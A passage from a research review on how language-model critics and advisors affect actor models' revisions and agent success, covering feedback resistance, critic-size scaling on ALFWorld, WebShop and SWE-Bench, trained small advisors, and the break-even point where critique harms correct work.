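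On PIE, the worked example in the critic's instructions is faulty. The original program counts duplicates slowly by scanning the whole list for each value, and the draft already fixes this with a frequency table. The example critique still lists the repeated scanning as a fault and recommends a frequency table. A critic of any size that imitates this example will describe the original program's faults and overlook the draft's, which could help explain why critic size made so little difference on PIE.

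Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested critiques that differed in quality in *Seq@K*. Actors answered questions that required specialised knowledge, and critics commented with or without access to the grading criteria. The table gives the share of initially failed criteria that a later attempt met, across five actors with 30 tasks each.

| What the actor received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
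| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 36.5% |
| A message that the answer had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a critic without the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a critic with the criteria | 73.8% |

The same actors repaired twice as many failures when the critic knew what was wrong as they did with uninformed critics, whose comments helped no more than another try. The actors' ability to revise was therefore not the limit with the uninformed critics. This comparison overstates how much a more capable critic could help, though, because some criteria are hard to guess from the task. One task required a strength coach for women to refuse to help a member of a men's netball team and to cite the user's gender explicitly in the refusal. No critic, however capable, would reliably have predicted that the refusal had to cite gender.

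The same example also supports the view that the actor can be the obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused correctly but gave the netball team as its reason. The feedback specified gender as the reason to give, but the model only reworded its refusal on each attempt and failed all five times.

### Whether refiners revise or solve again

A large actor model may improve a draft without using the critique, because it can solve the problem itself. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with a particular misconception and then received feedback. Stronger models were more likely to switch to the right answer even when the feedback was generic or addressed a different misconception. In one case, Qwen3-80B-Thinking made the same correction whether the feedback was relevant or not.

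If Yang and colleagues' larger refiners started over, part of the refiner's range reflects skill at the task rather than at revising. This can't explain everything, because a refiner that started over would score the same whichever model wrote the draft. With a 32B critic and a 32B refiner, changing the drafting model still moved the PIE score by up to 28 points. One could separate the two skills by giving each refiner critiques written for other drafts and measuring how much of its gain remained.

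### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Another way to find the actor's limit is to make the critique as good as possible and see which errors remain. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, where available, a full worked solution. The critic had to explain the actor's mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter removed the answer if the critic included it anyway. The actor then tried again up to ten times, each time seeing all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The actors were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before answering. They answered nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic.

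All the actors improved, mostly within the first two to four rounds, and then levelled off. The researchers compared each actor's score with a target, the score it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. On the 2024 AIME, the best actors ended 15 to 25 points short of their targets, and on GPQA 3 to 8 points short. No actor got above 20% on an artificial arithmetic task that applied base-16 rules to ordinary decimal numbers.

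For each problem that the two Claude actors never solved, a model then identified the cause of failure. Its labels matched human labels in 96% of a sample. "Feedback resistance", meaning that the actor did not use clear and accurate feedback, accounted for 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and actor. Poor feedback caused most of the rest. On one general-knowledge test, it caused nearly a third of the failures even though the critic knew the answer.

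"Resistance" can mean that an actor ignores good advice, or that it accepts the advice but lacks the skill to carry it out, as seems likely in the base-16 task. The researchers tested several explanations for resistance and found little support for any. Resistance was no higher when the actor was confident, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different actors also failed to correct their answers on different questions, which suggests that passing the revision to another model might sometimes help.

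The percentages can also make the problem look larger than it is. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is about five to seven problems. On GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 96.5% of the questions, which leaves few failures to explain. GPQA is multiple-choice and a question counted as solved if any of ten attempts was correct, so guessing could have raised the scores, but the actors rarely tried the options one by one and often repeated one or two wrong answers.

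The critic also mattered more in this experiment than in Yang and colleagues' size test. With feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout scored 33.3 points higher on AIME, or ten more problems out of 30, than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Good feedback therefore made a large difference before the actors reached their limit.

### How much the limit depends on the actor

Later experiments found that strong actors can use feedback almost fully. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After every attempt, the actor received the requirements it had missed. An answer counted as successful only if it met every requirement on the checklist.

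| Actor | First attempt (%) | Fifth attempt, no feedback (%) | Fifth attempt, with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |

Revision is clearly a bottleneck for the small actors, since most of their answers still failed after four rounds of precise feedback. It hardly limited Claude Opus 4.1, whose problem was finding out what to fix, which is the critic's job. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it saw the complete checklist but was not told which items it had missed. Most of its improvement therefore came from knowing the standard rather than from knowing its own failures. Lee and colleagues derived many of the checklists from reference answers, so the feedback may sometimes have given away part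 of the answer. That would help explain why their strong actors did so much better than those in *Feedback Friction*, where the critic had to withhold the answer.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program instead of a model as the critic. The program checked requirements such as an exact word count or a forbidden word, and reported every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, the average success rate across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best current models therefore have almost no trouble using the feedback on these tasks.

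Size predicted success within the Qwen3 family but not between families. The average success rate rose from 17.4% at 1.7B to 56.0% at 32B, yet Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%. To check whether Llama had simply started from better drafts, the researchers had different models revise the same ones. Llama succeeded on 84.6% of the drafts that Qwen3 14B had written for the word-count task, while Qwen3 14B succeeded on 15.8%. Counting words is a narrow skill, but the result suggests that parameter count can be a poor measure of the ability to revise.

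Weaker actors often got stuck repeating earlier attempts. In 84.8% of the failed runs on the word-count task, the actor produced a text identical to one it had already written. Yen and colleagues saw similar repetition in programming, where Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions and Sonnet 4.6 never did.

Gumaan (2026) offers a possible reason in *Feedback That Backfires*. Six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, chose among four actions after one had failed. Showing them the failed action and its error message raised their probability of repeating the action from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this effect came from the action's text, which the models tended to copy, and the content of the error message mattered little. Replacing the action's text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The models are too small for these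 results to explain the behaviour of a 32B actor, but they are close in size to the refiner that did the most damage in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Removing old attempts does not reliably fix failed revisions. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and feedback, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself on its next try fell by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate on these difficult cases rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%.

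### How the critique reaches the actor

The same model can use good advice better in one system than in another, so the limit does not lie only in the actor. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements in which gpt-oss-120B played every role on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. When a critique was useful, the separate solver changed its answer 33.6% of the time and repaired it 5.1% of the time. In the discussion, these rates were 93.5% and 28.6%.

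The separate reviewer was the more accurate critic, with 86% of its error warnings correct, compared with 64% in the discussion. Even so, the discussion solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%), though it used about 50% more tokens. The comparison is weaker because copies in the discussion could change the shared answer themselves, so some of the 93.5% may be cases where a critic made the repair itself without any persuasion.

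Two further tests changed only how the reviewer's comments reached the solver. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each comment lowered accuracy. Placing the comments directly in the solver's working context made it act on them more often, but closed only part of the gap. Developers can thus get an actor to act on critique somewhat more often without a better actor or critic.

### Rejected actions in agents

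An agent that receives a critique in the middle of a task has to find another way forward, which may be harder than correcting a finished draft. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. A critic checked each proposed action against the rules and either approved it or rejected it with a reason. The actor could try again after a rejection, but after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through. In each run, the same model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, served as both actor and critic.

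In one successful example of the intended process, the actor tried to change a flight booking without checking who the customer was. The critic cited the rule, and the actor apologised, asked for identification and then completed the change. Sah and colleagues write that such recoveries were rare and that in nearly 85% of interventions the actor failed to find a safe alternative and stalled or went in circles. They conclude that the actor's ability to recover is the bottleneck, since the critics were good at spotting violations.

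Their other figures don't fit that description well. More than 95% of rejections were not followed by another, so the actor's next proposal usually satisfied the critic. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and one of those succeeded. The 85% seems instead to be the share of runs that failed for any reason. The published recovery rates average about 15% over all interventions, and a recovery here means that the agent completed the whole task after at least one intervention.

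These agents also failed most of the time without any intervention. Runs with no rejections and no tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7%. The small difference suggests that most failures after a rejection happened because the tasks were hard for these models. Some rejections were also mistaken because the critic confused permitted identity checks with forbidden changes. The 28 runs that got stuck are better evidence for the view, since the critic gave the same reason for rejection three times and the actor still could not satisfy it. But they make up less than 1.5% of the runs with a critic, and the study does not cover larger models.

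### What should happen as actors improve

If the actor's ability to revise sets the limit, a critique of the same quality should become more valuable as actors improve, because better actors repair more of their errors and break less of their correct work. The benefit should shrink again once few errors remain. The formula from the beginning, gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d, shows both effects. The numbers below are invented.

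| Actor | Wrong at first (p) | Recovery rate (r) | Disruption rate (d) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 20% | +4.0 points |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 5% | +22.5 points |
| Strong | 10% | 80% | 2% | +6.2 points |

Lee and colleagues' results fit the predicted rise in gains with actor ability. Among five models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the gain from feedback grew from 22 points at 1.5B to 42 at 7B, 47 at 14B, 51 at 32B and 53 at 70B. Kim and colleagues likewise found that larger actors gained more from the same critique. One exception is GPT-5, which started from a higher score than Claude Opus 4.1 but gained 52 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 gained 80. All the actors initially solved less than a third of the problems, so the benchmark can't show the decline that should follow the rise.

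Yen and colleagues' results suggest that the turning point depends on the task. On a benchmark of complex instructions, the best and worst actors were 33.3 points apart after five independent attempts but only 6.7 points apart after five attempts with detailed feedback, because the feedback was easy enough for the weaker actors to follow. On a set of programming problems, feedback widened the gap from 10.8 to 51.7 points, because some actors used the details of failed tests much better than others. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, a model's gain from feedback was almost unrelated to its gain from extra independent attempts (correlation −0.08). A developer therefore can't infer one gain from the other and has to test each actor with the kind of feedback it will receive.

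The prediction also assumes that the critiques stay equally good as the actor improves. This is unlikely if the critic stays the same, because Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger actor's errors are harder to catch. A developer who upgrades the actor but keeps the old critic may get a smaller gain from revision, even though the new actor is better at revising.

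## Whether larger critics help agents more

A larger critic should raise an agent's success rate if the critic has to know something the actor doesn't. It should add little if pointing out a mistake is enough, or if the actor's ability to revise sets the limit. On tasks with a single answer, Yang, Harris and colleagues found that the critic's size mattered less than the size of the other models. Agents may be different, because one good suggestion early in a run can prevent many wasted steps. Anthropic's advisor tests included no weaker critic, so they can't show whether a stronger one helps agents more.

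### When the system calls the critic

Park and colleagues tested weaker, equal and stronger critics with the same actor. Their main benchmark is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as putting two pillows on a sofa. The agent has to find the objects first, and it can't see inside a cupboard until it opens the door.

At each step the environment lists the n actions that are possible. The actor gives each action a a probability q(a), based on how likely it is to write that action. Two numbers then measure how unsure it is:

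H = −(1 / ln n) Σ q(a) ln q(a)

m = ln q(a₁) − ln q(a₂)

The first is the normalised entropy, which is 0 when the actor puts all its probability on one action and 1 when it spreads it evenly. The second compares the most probable action, a₁, with the runner-up, a₂, and is 0 when they tie. The system calls the critic when

H + [m < 0.2] > 0.4,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the top action is less than about 22% more probable than the runner-up, and as 0 otherwise. A near-tie therefore always triggers a call, and without one the entropy has to exceed 0.4. Entropy alone would miss many near-ties. In a room with 30 possible actions, an exact tie between two of them gives an entropy of only 0.2.

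In one example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task is to buy a red T-shirt for under $20, and the page lists one at $25 and another at $18. The actor favours the $25 shirt, but the entropy is 0.33 and the margin m is only 0.04, so the system calls the critic. The critic flags the $25 shirt as over budget and suggests the $18 one, which the system adds to the basket.

### One actor with three critics

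The table shows how a 7B actor did on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks.

| Critic | Tasks solved (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | |
| 3B | 76.9 | 51.5 |
| 7B | 78.3 | 52.9 |
| 14B | 82.1 | 56.7 |

The 3B critic produced about 91% of the 14B critic's gain. The curve looks even flatter when plotted against the critics' solo scores instead of their parameter counts. Working alone, the 3B model solved 21.6% of the tasks and the 14B model solved 77.2%. The 14B model scored 52 points higher than the actor when both worked alone, but as a critic it raised the score only 4 points more than a second copy of the actor did.

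With 134 tasks, however, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the scores with the smallest and largest critics differ by only seven tasks. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −4 to +15 points, so the critic's size might make no difference or a substantial one.

### Where the 50-point gain comes from

The gain of more than 50 points with a 3B critic comes mostly from the critic, but partly from training during the test. After every ten successful tasks, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the actor on the actions from its successful runs, including actions the critic had suggested, and used the updated actor for the remaining tasks. With this training but no critic, the 7B actor reached 30.2% in one experiment and 33.0% in another. Without the training, it solved 24.6% of the tasks alone and 72.3% with a critic of its own size.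 On 140 new tasks, adding a critic raised the untrained actor's success rate from 25.7% to 70.7%.

The training still complicates the comparison between critic sizes, because a critic that leads to more successes also gives the actor more examples to learn from. The results in the table therefore reflect both the quality of the advice and the amount of training.

The critic doesn't need to be better at the task than the actor. A 3B actor with a 3B critic solved 69.4% of the tasks, 48 points more than the actor solved alone. The critic is the same model, instructed to check that the actor has identified the right object, notice repeated failures and visits to places already found empty, and pick a valid next action. Small agents often get stuck in loops, and anything that breaks the loop may help them complete the task. One could test this by making the actor choose again under its own instructions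 at the same uncertain steps, or by taking its second choice. Park and colleagues ran neither control, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the content of the critique.

In Park and colleagues' design, the system carries out the critic's suggestion directly, so the actor does not have to understand it or work out how to follow it. This is closer to letting the critic take over for two or three steps than to revision. Kim and colleagues found that small actors followed a larger critic's advice less closely. Removing that obstacle should favour large critics, which makes the flat curve more surprising.

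The gate, by contrast, limits what a strong critic can add. It depends only on the actor's uncertainty, so the system never calls the critic when the actor is confident but wrong. Park and colleagues compared the actor's moves at 178 steps in BabyAI-Text, a grid world with written instructions, with those of a planning program. The actor disagreed with the program 45.5% of the time in the quarter of steps with the highest gate scores, and still disagreed 17.8% of the time in the quarter with the lowest scores, where it was most confident. Not every disagreement is a mistake, but the critic can't correct the ones that are if the system doesn't call it.

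A stronger critic is also worth calling more often. Park and colleagues estimate the benefit of a call as

P(actor is wrong) × P(critic corrects it) × value of the correction,

and argue that the system should call the critic when this exceeds the cost. A critic that corrects more errors justifies a call at a lower risk of error. The thresholds stayed the same for all models, though, so the larger critics may have had too few chances to help.

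### Pairs of equal size

Park and colleagues also tested actors with critics of the same size on all three benchmarks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved without a critic, with a critic at uncertain steps, and with a critic at every step.

| Benchmark | Size of both models | No critic | Critic when unsure | Critic at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3B | 21.6 | 69.4 | 59.0 |
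| | 7B | 25.4 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| | 14B | 77.2 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| | 32B | 79.1 | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| BabyAI-Text | 3B | 34.0 | 61.8 | 52.3 |
| | 7B | 38.1 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| | 14B | 53.3 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| | 32B | 61.7 | 82.8 | 86.2 |
| WebShop | 3B | 10.9 | 34.2 | 25.7 |
| | 7B | 13.2 | 37.0 | 33.2 |
| | 14B | 18.9 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| | 32B | 25.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |

The actor and critic grow together in this table, so it does not isolate the critic's effect. Combined with the 7B actor's results, it does allow a rough comparison of the two roles on ALFWorld. Replacing the 3B actor with a 7B one added 7.5 points with a 3B critic, while replacing the 7B actor with a 14B one added nothing with a 14B critic. Park and colleagues call the actor's size the main driver of performance, which is true without a critic, where the 14B actor beat the 7B one by 52 points. With a critic, the actor's size and the critic's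 size had similar effects in these few comparisons, and neither effect was large.

The jump in solo scores between 7B and 14B also appears only on ALFWorld. Solo scores rise more gradually on the other two benchmarks, where the critic helped the 14B and 32B actors by 21 to 27 points, compared with 5 to 8 on ALFWorld. The benefit therefore does not always fade as the actor gets larger, though it did on ALFWorld, where the larger actors had few failures left to fix.

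On WebShop, the pair of 3B models solved 34.2% of the tasks, about the same as GPT-4.1 alone (33.5%). A 3B critic is unlikely to know anything about shopping that GPT-4.1 doesn't, so it probably helped by checking the product against the request before each uncertain click, as in the T-shirt example.

### Calling the critic at every step

Size mattered more when the system called the critic at every step. On ALFWorld, the 3B pair scored 10 points lower this way than with the gate, while the 32B pair scored only one point lower. The 3B pairs had similar losses on the other two benchmarks. Most steps need no correction, so consulting a weak critic at every step gives it many more chances to interfere with a good choice. The gate keeps a weak critic away from the steps where it would do the most harm, which may be why the 3B critic did so well in the main comparison. The gate also saves money,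 since the 7B pair used 56,000 tokens per task with it and 273,000 with a critic at every step.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Park and colleagues report two ALFWorld scores for the 7B pair with a critic at every step, 74.8% in the scaling table above and 62.0% in a test that removes parts of the system one at a time. Constant critique therefore lowers the score by either 4 or 16 points. Fine-tuning in only one of the runs could explain the difference, since LAC, an earlier method that also consults a critic at every step, scored 61.2% without fine-tuning and 74.2% with it. The 32B result for BabyAI-Text, the only one in which constant critique beat the gate, may be a copying error, because its success rate and token count are both identical to those for ALFWorld.

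### Claude Opus 4.6 as critic for a coding agent

Gandhi and colleagues tested a much wider range of critics in a setting closer to revision. The critics were not allowed to suggest specific commands, so the actor had to work out how to follow their advice. They kept the actors frozen and tested them on the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified. The table shows the results for one actor, Qwen3-32B.

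| Critic | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on Opus 4.6's critiques | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8 |

Here a stronger critic made a large difference, far larger than chance would produce with 500 issues. A second training stage taught the 4B critic to prefer correct, clear guidance. This added 0.6 to 5.0 points across six actors, so even after both stages the 4B critic was still more than ten points behind Opus with this actor.

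With the untrained 4B critic, the agent submitted its work before running out of steps in 90.0% of runs, up from 74.8%, but the share of issues it resolved rose by only 1.4 percentage points. A small critic can evidently keep an agent from wasting steps without helping it understand the bug. Part of the increase in submissions may come from a reminder that the system adds when two-thirds of the steps are gone.

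Gandhi and colleagues also had a language model judge 132 critiques to see what the small critic lacked. They found that 67% of Opus's critiques gave correct, specific guidance, compared with 29% of the fine-tuned small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The small critic was nearly as good as Opus at naming the kind of error the agent had made, but worse at saying what to do next, which requires understanding the code.

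Two causes probably explain why Gandhi and colleagues' result differs from the flat curve on ALFWorld. The capability gap between a 4B model and Opus 4.6 is far larger than the gap between 3B and 14B models, and the tasks require different kinds of help. In a simulated kitchen, the actor may only need a reminder that it has already searched a drawer, whereas fixing a software bug may require an idea that neither the actor nor a small critic would produce.

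Small critics still helped larger actors on the same benchmark once Gandhi and colleagues had trained the critics. The six actors gained 5.6 to 16.0 points. GPT-OSS-120B, which has at least fifteen times as many parameters as its critic, gained 14.4. The gains were smaller, at 2.6 to 3.6 points, on a version of the benchmark in seven other programming languages.

### Small critics that learned the task

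Training could make a small critic better at finding errors, or it could teach the critic how to do the task. These effects are hard to separate in *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called Critique-Guided Improvement. The actor, Llama-3-8B, proposes five candidate actions at each step. An 8B critic judges whether each one is valid, useful and efficient, grades it from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a change. The actor then writes its final action.

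To train the critic, the researchers gave a GPT-4-class model an expert's solution to each task and had it write critiques. They kept only the critiques from runs that succeeded. They compared the trained critic with GPT-4o, first for an unmodified actor and then for one trained on expert solutions. Besides WebShop, they used ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, and TextCraft, where the agent makes items from the game Minecraft. The scores are out of 100.

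| Actor | Critic | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | None | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| | The actor itself | 1.5 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 10.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.8 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| | Trained 8B critic | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Trained on expert solutions | None | 76.1 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| | The actor itself | 50.2 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 34.1 |
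| | GPT-4o | 55.7 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
| | Trained 8B critic | 74.7 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 62.2 |

With the unmodified actor, the 8B critic beat GPT-4o by 29 points on average. GPT-4o was a stronger model, but it had not been trained on expert solutions and averaged only 45.5 as an actor on these tasks. The 8B critic had learned what experts do and used this to guide the actor one step at a time. Once the actor had also learned from expert solutions, the same critic's gain fell from 49 points to 11, and on WebShop it disappeared.

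Yang, Ye and colleagues instead think the gain was smaller because fine-tuning made the actor worse at using critiques, and they have some evidence. Training the actor for three rounds on successful runs, together with examples of following critiques, raised the average to 74.2. When they left those examples out of the first round, the average was 50.4 instead of 68.5. But on WebShop, the score after three rounds was 76.2, the same as the fine-tuned actor reached with no critic. The simpler explanation for that benchmark is that the actor had already learned what the critiques covered.

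The researchers write that they drew 350 training tasks from the ScienceWorld test set. If any of these were also among the 200 tasks they used for scoring, the overlap would have inflated the critic's largest gain, which was on ScienceWorld.

### Advice before the work

Other researchers train small models to advise an agent before it acts. Such an advisor has no finished work to check for errors, so it can only supply knowledge or warn of mistakes that are common on that kind of task.

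Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small Qwen models, such as Qwen2.5 7B, to advise commercial models whose weights they could not change. They used reinforcement learning with the actor's final result as the reward. Training takes tens of thousands of calls to the actor, so they trained the advisor with a cheap actor and then paired it with a more expensive one.

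| Task and measure | Cheap actor | Alone | With advisor | Expensive actor | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 76.8 | GPT-5 | 31.2 | 53.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software issues, average steps taken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

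The most striking result, GPT-5's rise from 31.2% to 53.6% on tax returns, is a poor guide to what a small advisor can add to a strong model. Without the advisor, GPT-5 did far worse than the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and even with the advisor it stayed below GPT-4.1 mini's unaided score. The test set also had only 25 tax returns. In a revised version of the paper, GPT-5.2 rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, which suggests the advisor also helps an actor with a normal baseline, though the test set is just as small.

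Translation results for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, show that the value of such advice depends on how well the actor can already do the task. GPT-4o mini gained 12.7 points from an advisor trained to translate Kalamang. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points, but it already translated better alone than GPT-4o mini did with help. On competition mathematics, which commercial models already do well, a trained advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement.

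In the software test, the trained advisor achieved its aim of helping both Gemini models resolve issues in fewer steps without resolving fewer of them. Steps fell by 17% with Gemini 3 Pro. The abstract gives 24.6% for that model, but this figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before training, the advisor saved even more steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered the share of issues resolved from 61.2% to 52.6%.

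In the tax experiment, unlike the others, the advisor read a first attempt before commenting, which makes it a critic. Asawa and colleagues found that training on the tax task worked better this way than with advice given in advance, and they suggest that judging an attempt is easier than advising from scratch. Without training, though, the critic's comments lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 52.0%.

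In one of their experiments, on the Kalamang task, a 3B advisor raised a 7B actor's score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the actor directly raised it to 42.4. The advisor thus achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training.

### Advice that a rule can give

In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) analysed an agent's past failures and trained a small advisor to choose suitable warnings from a fixed list. The advisor reads only the request. A typical warning for financial research is to say when a company does not disclose a figure rather than leave the space blank.

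With advice from an 8B model, a commercial agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria on FrontierFinance, a set of 220 expert-written research questions, up from 52.9% without the advice. The agent's own high-effort setting reached 56.0% and cost $1.81 per question, compared with $1.14 for the advised agent. The agent belongs to Samaya, where Koyluoglu works, and each figure comes from a single run.

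Much of this gain did not depend on the advisor reading the question. In a second configuration, Koyluoglu counted only the criteria that graders had marked as essential. The agent met 53.9% of them without advice and 59.9% with the advisor. When every question came with the same instruction, to take figures from the tables in company filings, the agent met 57.9%. This instruction produced about two-thirds of the advisor's gain.

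In the WebShop experiment, a 4B advisor raised a 4B actor's score from 54.6 to 63.4. Koyluoglu had found that 69% of the actor's lost points came from failing to select options such as colour and size, so the most useful advice was to name the exact buttons to click. The request already contains these values, and a text-matching rule that copied them into the instructions raised the score by 8.95 points, slightly more than the advisor's 8.73. The other advice had some value, as the full version led to perfect purchases in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 19.4% with the options alone.

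If a rule that uses no model can do this well, WebShop is a weak test of a critic's capability. The rule's success also helps explain why even a 3B critic was so useful in Park and colleagues' WebShop tests. Their instructions told the critic to check details such as size, flavour and price, and these checks may address the same weakness.

How specific the advice was also mattered. A general instruction to inspect every option button didn't help the 4B shopping agent, but naming the button did. The much stronger finance agent gained mostly from general warnings. Koyluoglu suggests that only a strong actor can decide when a general warning applies. This would favour pairing weak critics with strong actors, as Jin and colleagues argue, because a strong actor needs less detailed advice. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two agents also did entirely different tasks.

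A small advisor helps much less when the request doesn't contain the information needed for good advice. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, the most useful advice would have named the right tables and columns. The 4B advisor had no access to the database's structure, and it raised accuracy only from 40.0% to 43.1%. By comparison, running each question with the strategy that had worked best for it in an earlier trial raised accuracy by 11.3 points. A larger advisor would face the same problem unless it had access to the database's structure.

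### Advice that changes nothing

Correct advice can also be useless if the agent already knows it. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that searches for flights well but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. After a failed booking, a reviewer might propose telling the agent to look up the number and giving it more detailed advice on searching. Both suggestions are sensible, but the agent already searches well, and teaching the advisor to repeat what the agent knows can weaken its advice elsewhere.

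The 8B advisors guide Gemini and Claude models and decide before every turn whether to give advice. They receive the results of earlier actions, so they can correct as well as plan. During training, the advisor predicts the actor's recorded response twice, with and without its advice. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the advice probably made little difference, and training skips the correction that a reviewer proposed for it. Decisions to stay silent can't pass this test because there is no advice to remove, so training keeps all the reviewer's corrections to them.

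On BFCL-v3, a test of calling software functions, agents with the resulting advisors scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher than agents whose advisors learned only from the final reward. To check whether the choice of corrections mattered, Agrawal and colleagues also trained advisors on the same number of randomly picked corrections. Their method beat this random selection by 2.5 to 4.9 points across BFCL-v3 and a second benchmark. All the advisors had 8B parameters, so training alone changed the result by about as much as Park and colleagues saw between a 3B and a 14B critic.

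### What a scaling curve would need

A proper scaling curve would plot an agent's success rate against the critic's capability, with a frozen actor and the same calls for every critic. The critics should come from one model family, and their scores when doing the task alone should range from much worse than the actor's to much better. On ALFWorld, two of Park and colleagues' three models were almost equally bad at the task alone, although the three sizes look evenly spaced.

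Critics of every size also need the same training, because only small critics in these agent studies were trained for the role. The comparison must separate the effect of a critic's advice from the effect of letting the critic choose the action. Researchers could run the same critic twice, once with the system carrying out its suggested action and once with the actor reading a comment that names no action. If size helps only in the first case, the larger critic is mainly a better actor. Testing the critics on a kind of task that was absent from their training would show whether they had learned to find errors or had only learned the task.

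An experiment would need about 1,000 independent attempts per critic to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 77% and 82%. That is seven times as many as ALFWorld's test set provides.

Gandhi and colleagues come closest to testing this, with six frozen actors, 500 tasks and the same opening steps in the runs with and without a critic. But they tested no critics between 8B parameters and Claude Opus 4.6, and they trained only the small ones to critique. Testing several critics between those sizes, all trained on the same critiques, would show whether the benefit rises steadily with size or appears only once the critic can understand the bug.

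## When critique breaks more correct work than it repairs

A critic that comments on everything can damage work that was already correct. Park and colleagues tested a 3B pair on ALFWorld, and it scored about 10 points lower when the critic commented at every step than when it commented only at uncertain steps.

### The break-even point

With s = 1 − p for the share of tasks that the actor gets right at first, the earlier formula for the revision gain becomes

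gain = (1 − s)·r − s·d.

This is positive when r > s(r + d), or

s < r / (r + d).

Suppose critique repairs 30% of an actor's wrong answers (the recovery rate) and breaks 5% of its correct ones (the disruption rate). If the actor gets 80 of 100 tasks right, critique repairs 6 and breaks 4, a gain of 2 points. If it gets 90 right, critique repairs 3 and breaks 4.5 on average, a loss of 1.5 points. Critique breaks even when the actor's initial accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%. The same critic can therefore help a weaker actor and harm a stronger one, even if the recovery and disruption rates are the same for both.

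The condition for a net gain from critique becomes much harder to meet as the actor approaches a perfect score. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) writes it as r > d·s/(1 − s), where s is the actor's success rate, r is the recovery rate (the share of failures the critic repairs), and d is the disruption rate (the share of correct work it breaks). At 75% success, the recovery rate must be more than three times the disruption rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times, so a critic that breaks more than 5.3% of the correct work can't produce a gain even if it repairs every failure.

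Reitich applies this accounting to a result from Huang and colleagues' 2023 work on self-correction. GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. It could have fixed at most the nine answers that were wrong at the start, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to incorrect ones.

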